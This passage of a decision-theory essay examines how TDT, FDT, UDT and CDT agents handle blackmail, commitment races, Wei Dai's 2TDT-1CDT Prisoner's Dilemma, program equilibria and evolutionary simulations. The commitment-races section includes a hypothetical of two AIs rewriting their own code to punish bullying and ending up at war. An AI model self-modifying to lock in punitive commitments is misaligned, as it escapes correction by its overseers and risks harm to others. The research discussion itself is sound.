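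To make this comparison, a TDT agent calculates what follows from each of her possible outputs. She refuses when giving in would bring enough additional demands to outweigh the harm she would avoid by giving in, and she can work this out without a definition of "threat". But the calculation requires her to know how the other party decides whom to approach, and a stranger making a demand has a strong incentive to misrepresent that.

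### When the threat has come anyway

Schwarz calls refusing blackmail "insane," as he does leaving the thousand in the transparent Newcomb problem. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so he may blackmail even someone who follows FDT. You are certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing cannot deter anybody. Schwarz says of course you should pay. FDT's reason for refusing is that people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but you have already received one.

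With these stakes, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, he has to threaten refusers less than a millionth as often as payers. If he mistakenly threatened one refuser in 10,000, refusing would cost $100 on average and paying at most $1, so an FDT agent would pay. Schwarz can suppose that the blackmailer is accurate enough. The agent then faces ruin to save $1, and her choice has the same defence that FDT's supporters give for leaving the thousand.

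Schwarz also makes the technical objection that FDT cannot be a theory of what would happen if an agent performed an act. In ordinary English, "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. Yet when an FDT agent works out the value of refusing, she mostly considers situations in which she receives no demand and so has nothing to refuse. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should say instead that she supposes her theory recommends the act. They can accept this without changing their advice, since their formula already sets the output of a function rather than an act. But they then cannot defend refusal by appealing to the ordinary meaning of "if I refuse".

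According to Schwarz, an agent can deter blackmailers without following FDT. In his example, Stormy knows about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than give in, refusing is the right choice under CDT. Stormy knows this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution could have produced such pride.

Pride and FDT lead to different choices when a threat does not depend on a forecast of the victim's response. A proud man refuses anyone who tries to humiliate him, while an FDT agent pays if refusing would not have made the demand less likely. Pride also doesn't help a person who lacks it. It explains how refusers could prosper, but not whether someone who cares only about money should refuse. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doesn't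 think this makes its advice correct.

### Threats that do not depend on a forecast

Samin calls a player with a fixed policy of making threats a "stone", and advises treating him like any other threatener. A commenter objects that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her car should swerve. Samin replies that an ordinary boulder is not a threat, because it rolls down the hill whatever drivers are disposed to do. But if someone has turned himself into a boulder because he expects people to swerve, they should not swerve for him.

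This is a sensible distinction, but the driver may not be able to tell the two boulders apart. People also have reasons to make themselves look like boulders. Another commenter gives the example of a company that answers complaints through staff who have no authority to change its terms. The company set it up this way so that arguing with them would be pointless. A customer should therefore think of the company as the other player.

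Some blackmailers make forecasts but have little reason to rely on them. Suppose publishing the secret would cost the mechanical blackmailer only $10 instead of $1,000,000. He should start the program whenever he thinks the chance of receiving $1,000 is above about 1 per cent. Unless he can identify refusers with near certainty, he will threaten them nearly as often as he threatens payers. Refusing then saves the agent very little and can cost her $1,000,000, so a TDT agent pays. She also pays a blackmailer who enjoys causing harm and would send his demands even if nobody ever paid.

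A refuser's protection therefore comes mostly from what the blackmailer stands to lose. The argument for refusing is strong in the FDT paper's example because carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer as much as the refuser. The argument is much weaker against an anonymous criminal who can publish a stranger's secrets at no risk to himself.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent can make a threat unprofitable without always refusing it. Samin recommends giving in with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better not to make the threat. The idea comes from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, in which children use it to divide sweets.

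Samin explains it with the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the second player considers $5 each fair, but the first offers her $4 and keeps $6. If she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, he gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he gains nothing by being unfair. If she rejected every unfair offer, he would also gain nothing by making one, but she would get nothing whenever he did.

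The same method works against the mechanical blackmailer, who gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if she does not. If she pays with probability 0.999, he can expect 0.999 × $1,000 − 0.001 × $1,000,000 = −$1, so he should leave her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she loses $1,999 on average, rather than the $1,000,000 she would lose by always refusing. Schwarz's question about what to do once the threat has come is then much less troubling, since she will almost certainly pay. But one time in a thousand, her policy still requires her to refuse and lose $1,000,000.

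A threatener who expects to lose only $1 might easily persuade himself to try. She can deter him more strongly by refusing 1 per cent of the time, which lowers his expected result to −$9,010 but raises her own average loss to $10,990 if he threatens her anyway. She also needs to know roughly what he stands to gain and lose. If she knows nothing about this, Samin advises refusing outright, which again risks refusing someone who cannot be deterred.

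### Racing to commit

In all these examples the blackmailer adapts to the agent's policy. The argument for refusing is less secure if the agent adapts to the blackmailer's policy instead. *The Blackmail Equation*, a 2010 account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, describes a baron and a countess who have had an affair. Each loses 100 units of utility if the baron reveals it, and he wants her to pay him 10 to keep quiet. He chooses a policy, and she treats it as fixed and picks her best reply.

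| The baron's policy | The countess's best reply | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal the affair whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she refuses | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last policy, and the countess pays. Because he never has to carry out the threat, how badly doing so would hurt him doesn't matter to him. But if the countess had a fixed policy of refusing, and the baron treated that policy as a fact, he would do best to keep silent and she would lose nothing. They cannot both be right in assuming that the other will adapt.

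A commenter on Samin's post objects to the claim that sophisticated agents will not threaten each other, mainly because targets and threateners have the same kind of reason to be stubborn. The target wants a policy of ignoring threats so that threateners will give up, and the threatener wants a policy of ignoring refusals so that targets will give in. Other factors might favour the targets, such as their ability to cooperate with each other, but some might favour the threateners.

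Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what may happen when both sides understand this. He calls agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, and do not care how their present situation arose, both "bullies", because they make threats whenever threats are likely to work, and "cowards", because they give in to credible ones. In a game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Such an agent wins by visibly throwing away his steering wheel before his opponent does. If both drivers throw their wheels away without knowing that the other has, they crash.

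"Before" can mean before an agent learns what the other has committed to, not necessarily earlier in clock time, because once he learns it he will adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, while he still knows little, although both would benefit from thinking longer. Adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so it can be part of a race to commit first.

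*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two artificial intelligences that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and severely punish bullying. They have adopted slightly different formulas for dividing gains fairly, so a demand that one considers reasonable is bullying to the other. Years later they meet and end up at war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

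An obvious objection is that people seldom fight to the death over threats. Kokotajlo answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves, while a program could do so by changing its code. He remembers resolving to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he could not really commit to anything. But he is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

Samin's method could make such a clash less destructive. If one party sincerely thinks that $6 of the $10 is fair and the other thinks $5 is, they would still agree about five times in six. A commenter doubts that this would work in complicated disputes, where ideas of fairness may differ so much that agents reject nearly every proposal. The method also does not follow from any agreed formal theory. When one commenter asked for a mathematical version, another recalled Yudkowsky saying that this was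 an open problem.

More recent work has not settled the matter. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. He kept the narrower claim that his proposal could prevent disaster when both sides race to commit and their demands overlap a little. An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk on "safe Pareto improvements" also refers to *The Commitment Races problem*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, for example by making a failed negotiation less destructive, without first deciding whose demands are fair.

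## Choosing a player to send into a Prisoner's Dilemma

Wei Dai replied to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on the day Yudkowsky posted it in August 2009. He described a game that he said TDT "clearly loses" and CDT "clearly wins". TDT players do badly in this game because they cannot tell which of their opponents reason as they do, whereas a TDT agent does well in the blackmail cases because the blackmailer can foresee her policy.

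### Two TDT programs and a newcomer

Omega has built two programs that follow TDT and cannot rewrite themselves. One's only goal is to make paperclips, and the other's is to make staples. He asks a third party, the sender, to write another program, and he shows its code to the first two. He then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither player learns which of the other two it is facing.

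| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Player defects | 6 | 1 |

The paperclips and staples are there to rule out cooperation from kindness. A commenter in the same discussion showed that even a little kindness can change the game. If a player values each point her opponent gets at 0.3 of a point of her own, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 6.5 to her and defecting is worth 6. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting is worth 1.3. She should then cooperate whatever her opponent does, so for her the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. With these payoffs, the same is true if she values her opponent's points at anything above 0.2 of her own.

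TDT players who care nothing for each other have a different reason to cooperate. If two players run the same decision computation, both get 1 if it yields "defect" and both get 5 if it yields "cooperate". *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* sets out this reasoning, then argues that it can fail for realistic twins. Dai assumes that the reasoning works for the two TDT programs even though they want different things.

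Suppose the sender submits a CDT program. It will defect, because defecting gains it a point whatever its opponent does. A TDT program that Omega picks has an even chance of facing the other TDT program or the CDT program. If its computation yields "cooperate", it expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If its computation yields "defect", either opponent will defect too, so it gets 1. Both TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 whenever it plays, whereas a TDT program in its place would get 5.

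She should send the CDT program, whether she follows CDT or TDT herself. The TDT programs read the code before they move, so her choice has the same consequences under either theory. Dai added that a TDT sender who had to play in person and could rewrite herself would turn herself into something that defects. He took this to prove that TDT is not reflectively consistent. Supporters of TDT had argued that CDT agents would want to replace their own theory, but in this game only the TDT agent would.

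### How many defectors will TDT players tolerate?

Dai considered only three players, but his payoffs also show what TDT players would do in a large population. Suppose that a share *p* of possible opponents runs TDT, that the rest always defect, and that nobody can tell them apart. A TDT player who cooperates expects 5*p*, and one who defects expects 1. TDT players therefore cooperate if *p* is greater than one fifth, which means that defectors make up less than four fifths of the population.

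| Share running TDT | A TDT player expects | A defector expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

As long as the TDT players cooperate, a defector expects 6*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 5*p* + 1, one point more than a TDT player. But once defectors exceed a fifth of the population, they too earn less than the 5 points everyone would get if all were TDT players. Each defector would still lose a point by cooperating, and if higher scorers left more descendants, defectors would spread.

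The payoff of 6 does not affect the four-fifths threshold. If it rose to 60, the TDT players would still cooperate, because a TDT player who defects expects any TDT opponent to defect too and so never expects to collect the 60. But the sender's gain from submitting a defector would rise from 1 point to 55.

The same calculation works when an opponent's reasoning only partly resembles the player's own. Let *a* be the probability that her opponent cooperates if her computation yields "cooperate", and *b* the probability if it yields "defect". Cooperating is worth 5*a*, and defecting is worth 6*b* + 1 × (1 − *b*) = 1 + 5*b*. She should cooperate if *a* − *b* is more than 0.2, meaning that her opponent is more than 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate if her computation yields "cooperate" than if it yields "defect". TDT has no general method for estimating that difference.

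### The card marked "D"

Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class of decision-determined problems, for which he had claimed reflective consistency. Two programs can make the same move in this game and get different payoffs, depending on how they arrived at it. A CDT program that defects gets 6. A TDT program that defected would get 1, because the other two would have reached the same answer.

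Yudkowsky had already named this gap in his July 2009 post, where he said that TDT worked only when the other players' choices were a function of the agent's own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is more complicated, because a player wants to cooperate only with someone who will cooperate if and only if she does. If he would cooperate regardless, she could exploit him. He wants the same of her, so each condition refers to the other without end. Yudkowsky could cut the regress short when the two players were in symmetrical positions, but he had no general solution.

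This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves agents who reason about each other's reasoning outside TDT's guarantee. Such agents are a large part of what a theory of prediction ought to cover.

Yudkowsky also compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT players may sensibly go on cooperating if they are unlikely to meet the cardboard. It will occasionally take 6 points from one of them, but that doesn't make it more rational than they are. He saw that this argument could be turned against him, because he counts it against CDT that a CDT agent does worse at Newcomb's problem than a card reading "take only the opaque box".

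He told the two apart by asking who wrote the card and why. A card that nobody wrote cannot adapt to any other game. The sender, though, wrote "D" because she had worked out that TDT players would cooperate anyway. On this view she is the one who defected, when she chose what to send, and the TDT players are entitled to respond to her choice and not just to the card. He also asked how the two TDT programs got into the game, if not through Omega. If sending a defector is always sensible, everyone will send one and get 1.

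### Deterring the sender

The TDT programs might defect whenever the sender submits a CDT program. The table shows what each player expects to get if Omega picks that player.

| The TDT programs' policy | She sends a TDT program | She sends a CDT program |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate whatever she sends | Hers 5, theirs 5 | Hers 6, theirs 2.5 |
| Defect if she sends a CDT program | Hers 5, theirs 5 | Hers 1, theirs 1 |

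If she expects the second policy, she will send a TDT program, and the TDT programs will lose nothing by having the policy. If she sends a CDT program anyway, they each lose 1.5 points by carrying out the policy, so they are now making a threat much as the blackmailer did.

Dai pointed out that the game then has at least two equilibria, combinations of policies where neither side would gain by changing its policy alone. In one, she sends a CDT program and the others put up with it. In the other, she sends a TDT program because they would punish anything else. Dai asked how to choose between them. Yudkowsky couldn't say, and listed "who acts first" among his open problems.

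Dai tried to remove the deterrent by changing the rules. In his first revision, Omega writes the TDT programs after receiving the sender's program, builds that program's code into their beliefs, and never tells them that the sender exists. Yudkowsky answered that the TDT programs could infer that somebody had chosen the program.

In Dai's next version, the agent plays for herself. The TDT programs read her code and move first, and she sees her opponent's move. If she follows CDT, she will defect whatever she sees. The TDT programs predict this and cooperate, for the same reason as before. According to Dai, an agent who starts with TDT would therefore rewrite herself as a CDT agent before they read her code. Yudkowsky objected that she would never need to rewrite herself. He argued that if becoming a defector were worthwhile, defecting as a TDT agent would be worthwhile too, and any threat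 against defecting would apply equally to becoming a defector.

Dai replied that an agent who rewrites herself to follow CDT does so as a disguise. Suppose everyone knows that most of the agents Omega invites to this game have followed CDT from the start. The TDT programs see only the finished code, so they cannot tell which agents converted. To punish the converts, they would have to defect against every CDT agent, losing 1.5 points each time, even though most of those agents never made a choice that anyone could deter. This makes the threat of punishment hard to believe. Dai admitted that he could not precisely define a believable threat between TDT agents.

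Another commenter thought that the disguise would lose its effect as more agents turned themselves into copies of a CDT agent, because the TDT programs would have more reason to suspect any CDT agent of having done so. Would-be exploiters would have to agree on who gets to use it. Deterrence therefore looks promising if nearly every CDT player was deliberately made one as a strategy, but not if most of them arose by accident.

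Yudkowsky accepted part of Dai's case. He thought a small group might do better by defecting if its members' choices were linked to each other's but not to the majority's, and if nobody could tell them from the majority. With Dai's payoffs, a group with a share *s* of the population would average 6(1 − *s*) + *s* = 6 − 5*s* by defecting, which is more than 5 if the group is smaller than a fifth of the population.

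It is hard to belong to such a group, because if every small group reasons this way, their choices are all linked and they form one large group. An agent can't escape a large group by acting at random either, because the others would have the same motive to do so. Yudkowsky also suggested that the majority might stop cooperating well before defectors reached four fifths. If it set the limit at 10 per cent, a group of 15 per cent that hoped to average 5.25 by defecting would get 1. He was very unsure whether this could work, since it again depends on who adapts to whom.

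### Which player moves first?

In an ordinary game, one player acts first and the other responds. When each player's choice depends on a forecast of the other's, the order in which they act doesn't determine who is responding to whom. Dai proposed ordering the moves by the players' ability to simulate each other instead.

Suppose Ann can fully simulate Ben, but he can't simulate her. She has to take his choice as given, so he can treat hers as a response to it. In this logical sense Ben moves first, even if Ann acts a year earlier. In a game of Chicken, he can commit to driving straight. Ann foresees this and swerves, so Ben's weaker computing power helps him win.

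Yudkowsky objected that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because she can always leave some of it unused. He took such regret as a sign that her theory is reflectively inconsistent. Dai replied that if Ann follows TDT, her decision to think less may be linked to the same decision by her opponents, and an opponent who cannot simulate her may not trust her. He called this the problem of "stupid winners" and asked for an explanation. He wondered whether he was like a two-boxer who demands to know why one-boxers keep getting rich.

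Yudkowsky was not convinced that stupid players do win. He thought computing power was a distraction, because a TDT agent needs very little of it to analyse a simple game. When the agent simulates an opponent who is simulating it, it sets its own output by surgery at that point, which ends the loop. A player too weak to do this cannot use TDT at all. Yudkowsky also argued that if both players want to be first in the order of moves, probably neither will be. This rules out a simple answer but does not supply another. He called the missing account of logical order "the real key issue" in Dai's game.

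Moving second can also be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate her opponent wins every round. If the two have equal computing power, each can protect herself by basing her move on the result of a calculation that takes all her time, so that her opponent can't finish it first. Commenters also gave the examples of war, where a general gains by knowing the enemy's plan, and haggling, where a buyer who is unsure of the fair price may prefer the seller to name one first.

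In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stronger player's knowledge can hurt both sides. Dai imagined two similar but not identical players who move in turn, the second of whom can simulate the first completely. Once she has calculated his move, she is certain of it and so no longer sees any link between it and her own choice, and she defects. He expects this and defects too, and they get 1 each. If she couldn't simulate him, they might both have cooperated and got 5 each.

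A commenter asked how the weaker player could predict the stronger one. The weaker player may not need to simulate the stronger one if he can work out that she will simulate him and then defect. Dai's own theory, UDT, does not prevent this outcome, because the agent's "mathematical intuition" determines how much it works out, and the agent doesn't choose that amount by its consequences. The same fault makes the agent stop paying once it has calculated the digit of pi. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

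### When programs can read their opponents

Game theorists study a related game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program may respond to any feature of its opponent's code. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) gives the deliberately pointless example of a program that cooperates only if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a".

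*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids endless mutual simulation. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation can start another, but each also has probability ε of stopping and cooperating. The chain therefore ends after about 1/ε steps on average, and both programs cooperate. If both players submit this program, they are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by submitting a different one.

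With Dai's payoffs and ε set at 0.01, a program that always defects would get 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.05 against this opponent, and a program that cooperates would get 5. A CDT sender who knew she faced this opponent would submit a cooperator.

In Dai's game, the TDT programs have read the defector's code but do not know whether they are facing it, so they cannot defect against it without risking defection against each other. If they could identify their opponents, the defector would lose its advantage. That still would not determine which equilibrium the players reach, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium and score 1 point each.

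### The puzzle since 2009

Dai still listed the game as an unsolved problem, "2TDT-1CDT", in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). One commenter saw no serious problem for TDT, arguing that it is always an advantage if other people think your choices are linked to theirs and you know they aren't, just as it is an advantage to be the only person who can cheat without getting caught. Dai answered that nobody in his game needs to be deceived. Everyone can know that there is a CDT agent among them and assign the right probability to meeting it, and it still does better than the rest. He is troubled that such an agent would not choose to become more like a UDT agent, which removes one of the main arguments for UDT.

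Part of the trouble comes from the players' conflicting goals. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* points out that if all the players want the same outcomes, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium and gives them the best result they can expect. An agent can then adopt UDT without finding out what the others use. The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because the players value the same outcome differently. If Dai's sender cared equally about everybody's points, she would submit a TDT program, since two cooperators get 10 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator get only 6.

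Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, replied to Dai that no decision theory could do best against every opponent. Any sensible player of Chicken swerves to avoid a rock. If an ideal theory gave a single answer for each game, two players following it would have to treat each other symmetrically, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would do better against one of them than they do against each other.

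The agents in Kosoy's unfinished theory start by demanding their best possible result, then lower their demands until some group of them can get what its members demand. Three identical agents of this kind would all cooperate in Dai's game. If one lowered its demands much more slowly than the other two, it could defect while they cooperated. If all three lowered their demands at very different speeds, they might all defect. A CDT agent could therefore adopt a version of the theory that lowers its demands slowly and be no worse off in this game.

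Dai thought this plausible if the mathematics worked out. He did not accept the comparison with the rock, because a rock is not a decision theory and so does not raise the question of which theory an agent should want to adopt. He also said he would find the solution unsatisfying if the starting assumptions that help determine an agent's stubbornness turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy replied that they are subjective, and that different assumptions do better in different worlds.

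## Players that reproduce

In Dai's game, the sender picks a CDT program because she expects it to score well, so the TDT programs can try to deter her. Because nobody can deter a mutation, a commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replaced the sender with evolution or random chance. If players with high scores leave more offspring, how they play also affects whom their descendants will meet.

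### Alice and Bob

The commenter imagines two parallel universes, each with a large population of TDT agents. In one, a girl named Alice follows TDT like everyone else. In the other, a boy named Bob looks like everyone else but follows CDT because of a random mutation. Both play many one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with neighbours who cannot tell which decision theory their opponent follows. The neighbours cooperate, so with Dai's payoffs Alice gets 5 points a game by cooperating and Bob gets 6 by defecting. The commenter asks what would keep agents like Bob rare.

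Nobody in the discussion calculates how fast defectors would spread, but Dai's payoffs are enough to do so. Suppose that 10 per cent of the population always defects, the rest use TDT, players meet at random, and each player has one child of her own kind per point she scores. A TDT player has 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 children on average, and a defector has 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Defectors then make up (0.1 × 5.5) ÷ (0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 4.5), or about 12 per cent, of the next generation.

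| Generation | Defectors' share | Children per TDT player | Children per defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 12% | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 24% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 55% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 74% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 13 | 83% | 1 | 1 |

By the thirteenth generation, defectors make up more than four fifths of the population, the threshold above which TDT players stop cooperating in Dai's game. Everyone now defects, as Bob does, and leaves one child, so the shares stop changing and TDT players remain in the population.

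Cooperating reduced the TDT players' share of the population, but it isn't obvious that they have lost. By the thirteenth generation, the original TDT players have an average of about 2.6 million descendants each. If they had all defected from the start, they would have kept 90 per cent of the population, but each would have had only one descendant in that generation.

This defence works only while the population can grow freely. If food is limited, and a random cull returns the population to its old size after every generation, a player's number of surviving children depends on how her score compares with the average. A gain that everybody shares therefore doesn't increase it. In the first generation, a TDT player who cooperates has 4.5 ÷ 4.6 = 0.98 surviving children, whereas she would have 1 if all the TDT players defected. TDT players who foresaw the cull would therefore defect immediately.

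### Three players who can read each other's code

Alice's neighbours cannot recognise Bob, so they can only cooperate with everyone or with no one. If players could read each other's code before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a TDT player would cooperate with another TDT player and defect against a defector. A LessWrong post from August 2011 described a three-player version in which defectors prosper even when everyone recognises them.

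Omega picks three players at random, wipes their memories and shows each player the source code of the other two. Each then privately cooperates or defects. A player who defects gives herself two children. A player who cooperates gives three children to each of the other two and none to herself. The children enter the population, but the players do not return to it. Each player wants as many children of her own as possible and does not care about her relatives or others who follow the same theory.

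| Others who cooperate | Her children if she cooperates | Her children if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| One | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 8 |

A player has two more children if she defects, whatever the others do, so CDT players defect. Three TDT players all cooperate, because they will make the same choice and six children are better than two. A TDT player defects against two defectors.

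When two TDT players meet one defector, he ends up with more children than either of them. If their computation yields "cooperate", each gets three children from the other. If it yields "defect", each gets two. They cooperate, although they know he is a defector and they cannot help each other without also helping him. He gets three children from each of them and gives himself two more, for a total of eight.

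Let *p* be the share of TDT players in a large population and *q* the share of defectors. A player meets two TDT players with probability *p*², one of each kind with probability 2*pq*, and two defectors with probability *q*². A TDT player therefore expects 6*p*² + 6*pq* + 2*q*² children, and a defector expects 8*p*² + 4*pq* + 2*q*². The TDT player expects 2*p*(*q* − *p*) more children than the defector, so TDT players multiply faster only while they are in the minority, and the population settles at half of each. Everyone then has 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population of TDT players alone.

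Other payoffs can lead to a far worse balance. Suppose defecting gives the defector 200 children and cooperating gives each of the other players 201. Two TDT players who meet a defector still cooperate, because 201 is more than 200. The same calculation now gives a difference of 2*p*(*q* − 100*p*), so defectors end up outnumbering TDT players by 100 to 1. Players then have about 200 children each, hardly more than if everyone defected, while players in a population made up only of TDT players would have 402 each.

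The post also introduces CliqueBots, programs that cooperate only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. TDT players treat them as defectors, since a CliqueBot will not cooperate with them. A CliqueBot has as many children as a defector would, except when it meets two other CliqueBots and has six instead of two. CliqueBots therefore replace the defectors. Once the defectors are gone, CliqueBots also multiply faster than TDT players, whatever the proportions of the two. In a population with half of each, a CliqueBot has 4.5 children on average and a TDT player has 3.5. In a large population that starts with all three kinds of player, the share of CliqueBots approaches 100 per cent.

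### Children or descendants

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, which the same writer posted that September, explains that the problem arose because the players cared only about their immediate children, while their success was measured over the long term. Such players have no reason to care whom their grandchildren will meet. If they cared about distant descendants, they would cooperate only when both other players followed TDT.

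When the two TDT players shut out a defector, each of them has two children instead of three, but the defector has six fewer. The table compares the two policies for a population that starts with half of each kind. It gives the average number of descendants that one original TDT player has in each generation, assuming that later TDT players keep to the same policy.

| Generation | Cooperate even if one opponent is a defector | Cooperate only with two TDT players |
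|---|---|---|
| Children | 3.5 | 3 |
| Grandchildren | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Great-grandchildren | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Great-great-grandchildren | 150 | 203 |

The stricter policy overtakes the other in the fourth generation, when TDT players make up 93 per cent of the population instead of half. A player who cares only about earlier generations should let the defector profit. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* warns that the solution may fail if the players suspect that Omega will soon stop the game, or if they care much less about later generations than about earlier ones. The solution also depends on the prizes being children. If Omega gave out something else the players valued, letting defectors profit would be the best policy in the long run too.

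When TDT players follow the stricter policy, they and CliqueBots each cooperate only with their own kind, so whichever group is larger grows faster. TDT players can also cooperate with other kinds of player when doing so gives them more children. For example, two TDT players who meet someone who always cooperates have six children each if they cooperate and five if they defect, so they cooperate. Two CliqueBots in the same position defect and have five each. *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* concludes that, at least in a more varied population, CliqueBots do worse because they treat every other theory as an enemy.

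The players who cared only about their own children did not lose by their own standard. When half the population defects, shutting defectors out would have given them 3 children each instead of 3.5. They lost only in share of the population, a measure they were free to ignore.

Their great-grandchildren have more reason to complain. As CliqueBots take over, almost every TDT player meets two of them and has only two children. She too cares only about her own children, but she has fewer of them because each generation of her ancestors chose what was best for itself and left the next one with worse opponents.

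TDT may give a later player a reason to act differently even if she cares only about her own children. Suppose she does not know which generation she belongs to and is playing with one TDT player and one defector. Her ancestors ran the same computation on the same information. If it yields "defect", they also refused to cooperate with defectors, so few defectors would be left for her to meet. She might recalculate the population, as the hitchhiker recalculates her rescue, and conclude that she would probably be playing with two TDT players and would have six children. She would then refuse to cooperate with the defector in front of her.

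Neither post considers this argument. It relies on the disputed rule about facts the agent has already observed, and it resembles Schwarz's example of the son whose father may have followed FDT. But if the rule is sound, the solution works as long as players see their ancestors' choices as depending on the same computation as their own, even if they don't care about their descendants.

### Topper's simulations

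Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested FDT by having FDT agents compete with CDT agents in computer simulations. He hoped this would settle some of the philosophical dispute by experiment.

His main simulation uses a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Of the 10,000 agents, a third follow FDT, a third always defect (as CDT agents would), and a third always cooperate. Before each game, an agent receives a signal about her opponent's type. The signal is right 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are split equally between the two wrong types.

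The agents play 100 games each against random opponents. One per cent of them then reproduce and 1 per cent die, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1 per cent change type at random.

An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" concludes that her opponent is probably another FDT agent. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal will make the same choice. Cooperating then has the higher expected value, so she cooperates. She defects on either of the other signals, because agents who always defect or always cooperate will do so whatever she chooses. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 points a game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. FDT agents come to dominate the population, and they also do well when Topper chooses the payoffs at random.

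Topper's defectors fail where Bob succeeds because FDT agents can usually recognise them. In a population of FDT agents, a lone defector gets 4.3 points a game, while the FDT agents average 6.7 against each other. They mistake him for one of themselves 5 per cent of the time. If he could send the signal "FDT" as reliably as they do, he would get 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The simulations do not include defectors who evolve such a disguise, although the mutation would be very advantageous.

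FDT agents also need fairly good signals. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, they never cooperated and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65 per cent, they eventually took over. Topper calls this a modest ability to read others, but it is greater than strangers showed in the experiments where they predicted each other's choices. With three types of agent and a signal that is right 65 per cent of the time, an FDT agent is 3.7 times as likely as a defector to give the FDT signal. The results of those experiments correspond to a ratio of about 1.5. With Topper's payoffs, people with that ability could not sustain cooperation in this way.

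Topper also started with about nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. FDT agents still took over, but only because random mutations raised their numbers until the two groups were about equal and cooperation became worthwhile. Without mutations, the ratio stayed at about nine to one. Going by his formula, the signal in this run was probably weak. With a signal that is right 65 per cent of the time, FDT agents should start to cooperate when they make up about 47 per cent of the population, which fits his result. With his usual 90 per cent signal, they should start at about 6.5 per cent, so a tenth of the population would be enough for them to cooperate from the start.

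He concludes that CDT agents are open to invasion and FDT agents are not. The claim about FDT agents depends on a simplification that he acknowledges. His FDT agents defect whenever a faulty signal misidentifies an opponent as another type, even when they know that the whole population is FDT. If they ignored the signals and always cooperated in that population, they would earn 7 points a game instead of 6.7. With his payoffs, ignoring the signals is better whenever FDT agents make up more than about 95 per cent of the population. But a few defectors could then exploit them and spread, as Bob does, until using the signals became worthwhile again. Better reasoning by the FDT agents would therefore leave a small, permanent minority of defectors.

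Topper's next game is the transparent Newcomb problem, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time and boxes that hold 10,000 and 1,000 points. An FDT agent expects 9,910 points and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT agents took over so quickly that it made little difference whether CDT agents began as half or all of the population. Topper then ran six trials with random payoffs and a predictor whose accuracy varied between 50 and 100 per cent. FDT agents quickly took over in three of them.

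These results follow from the payoffs, which nobody disputes. Counting offspring credits each theory with the boxes its followers get to face, and Schwarz objected to measuring success that way.

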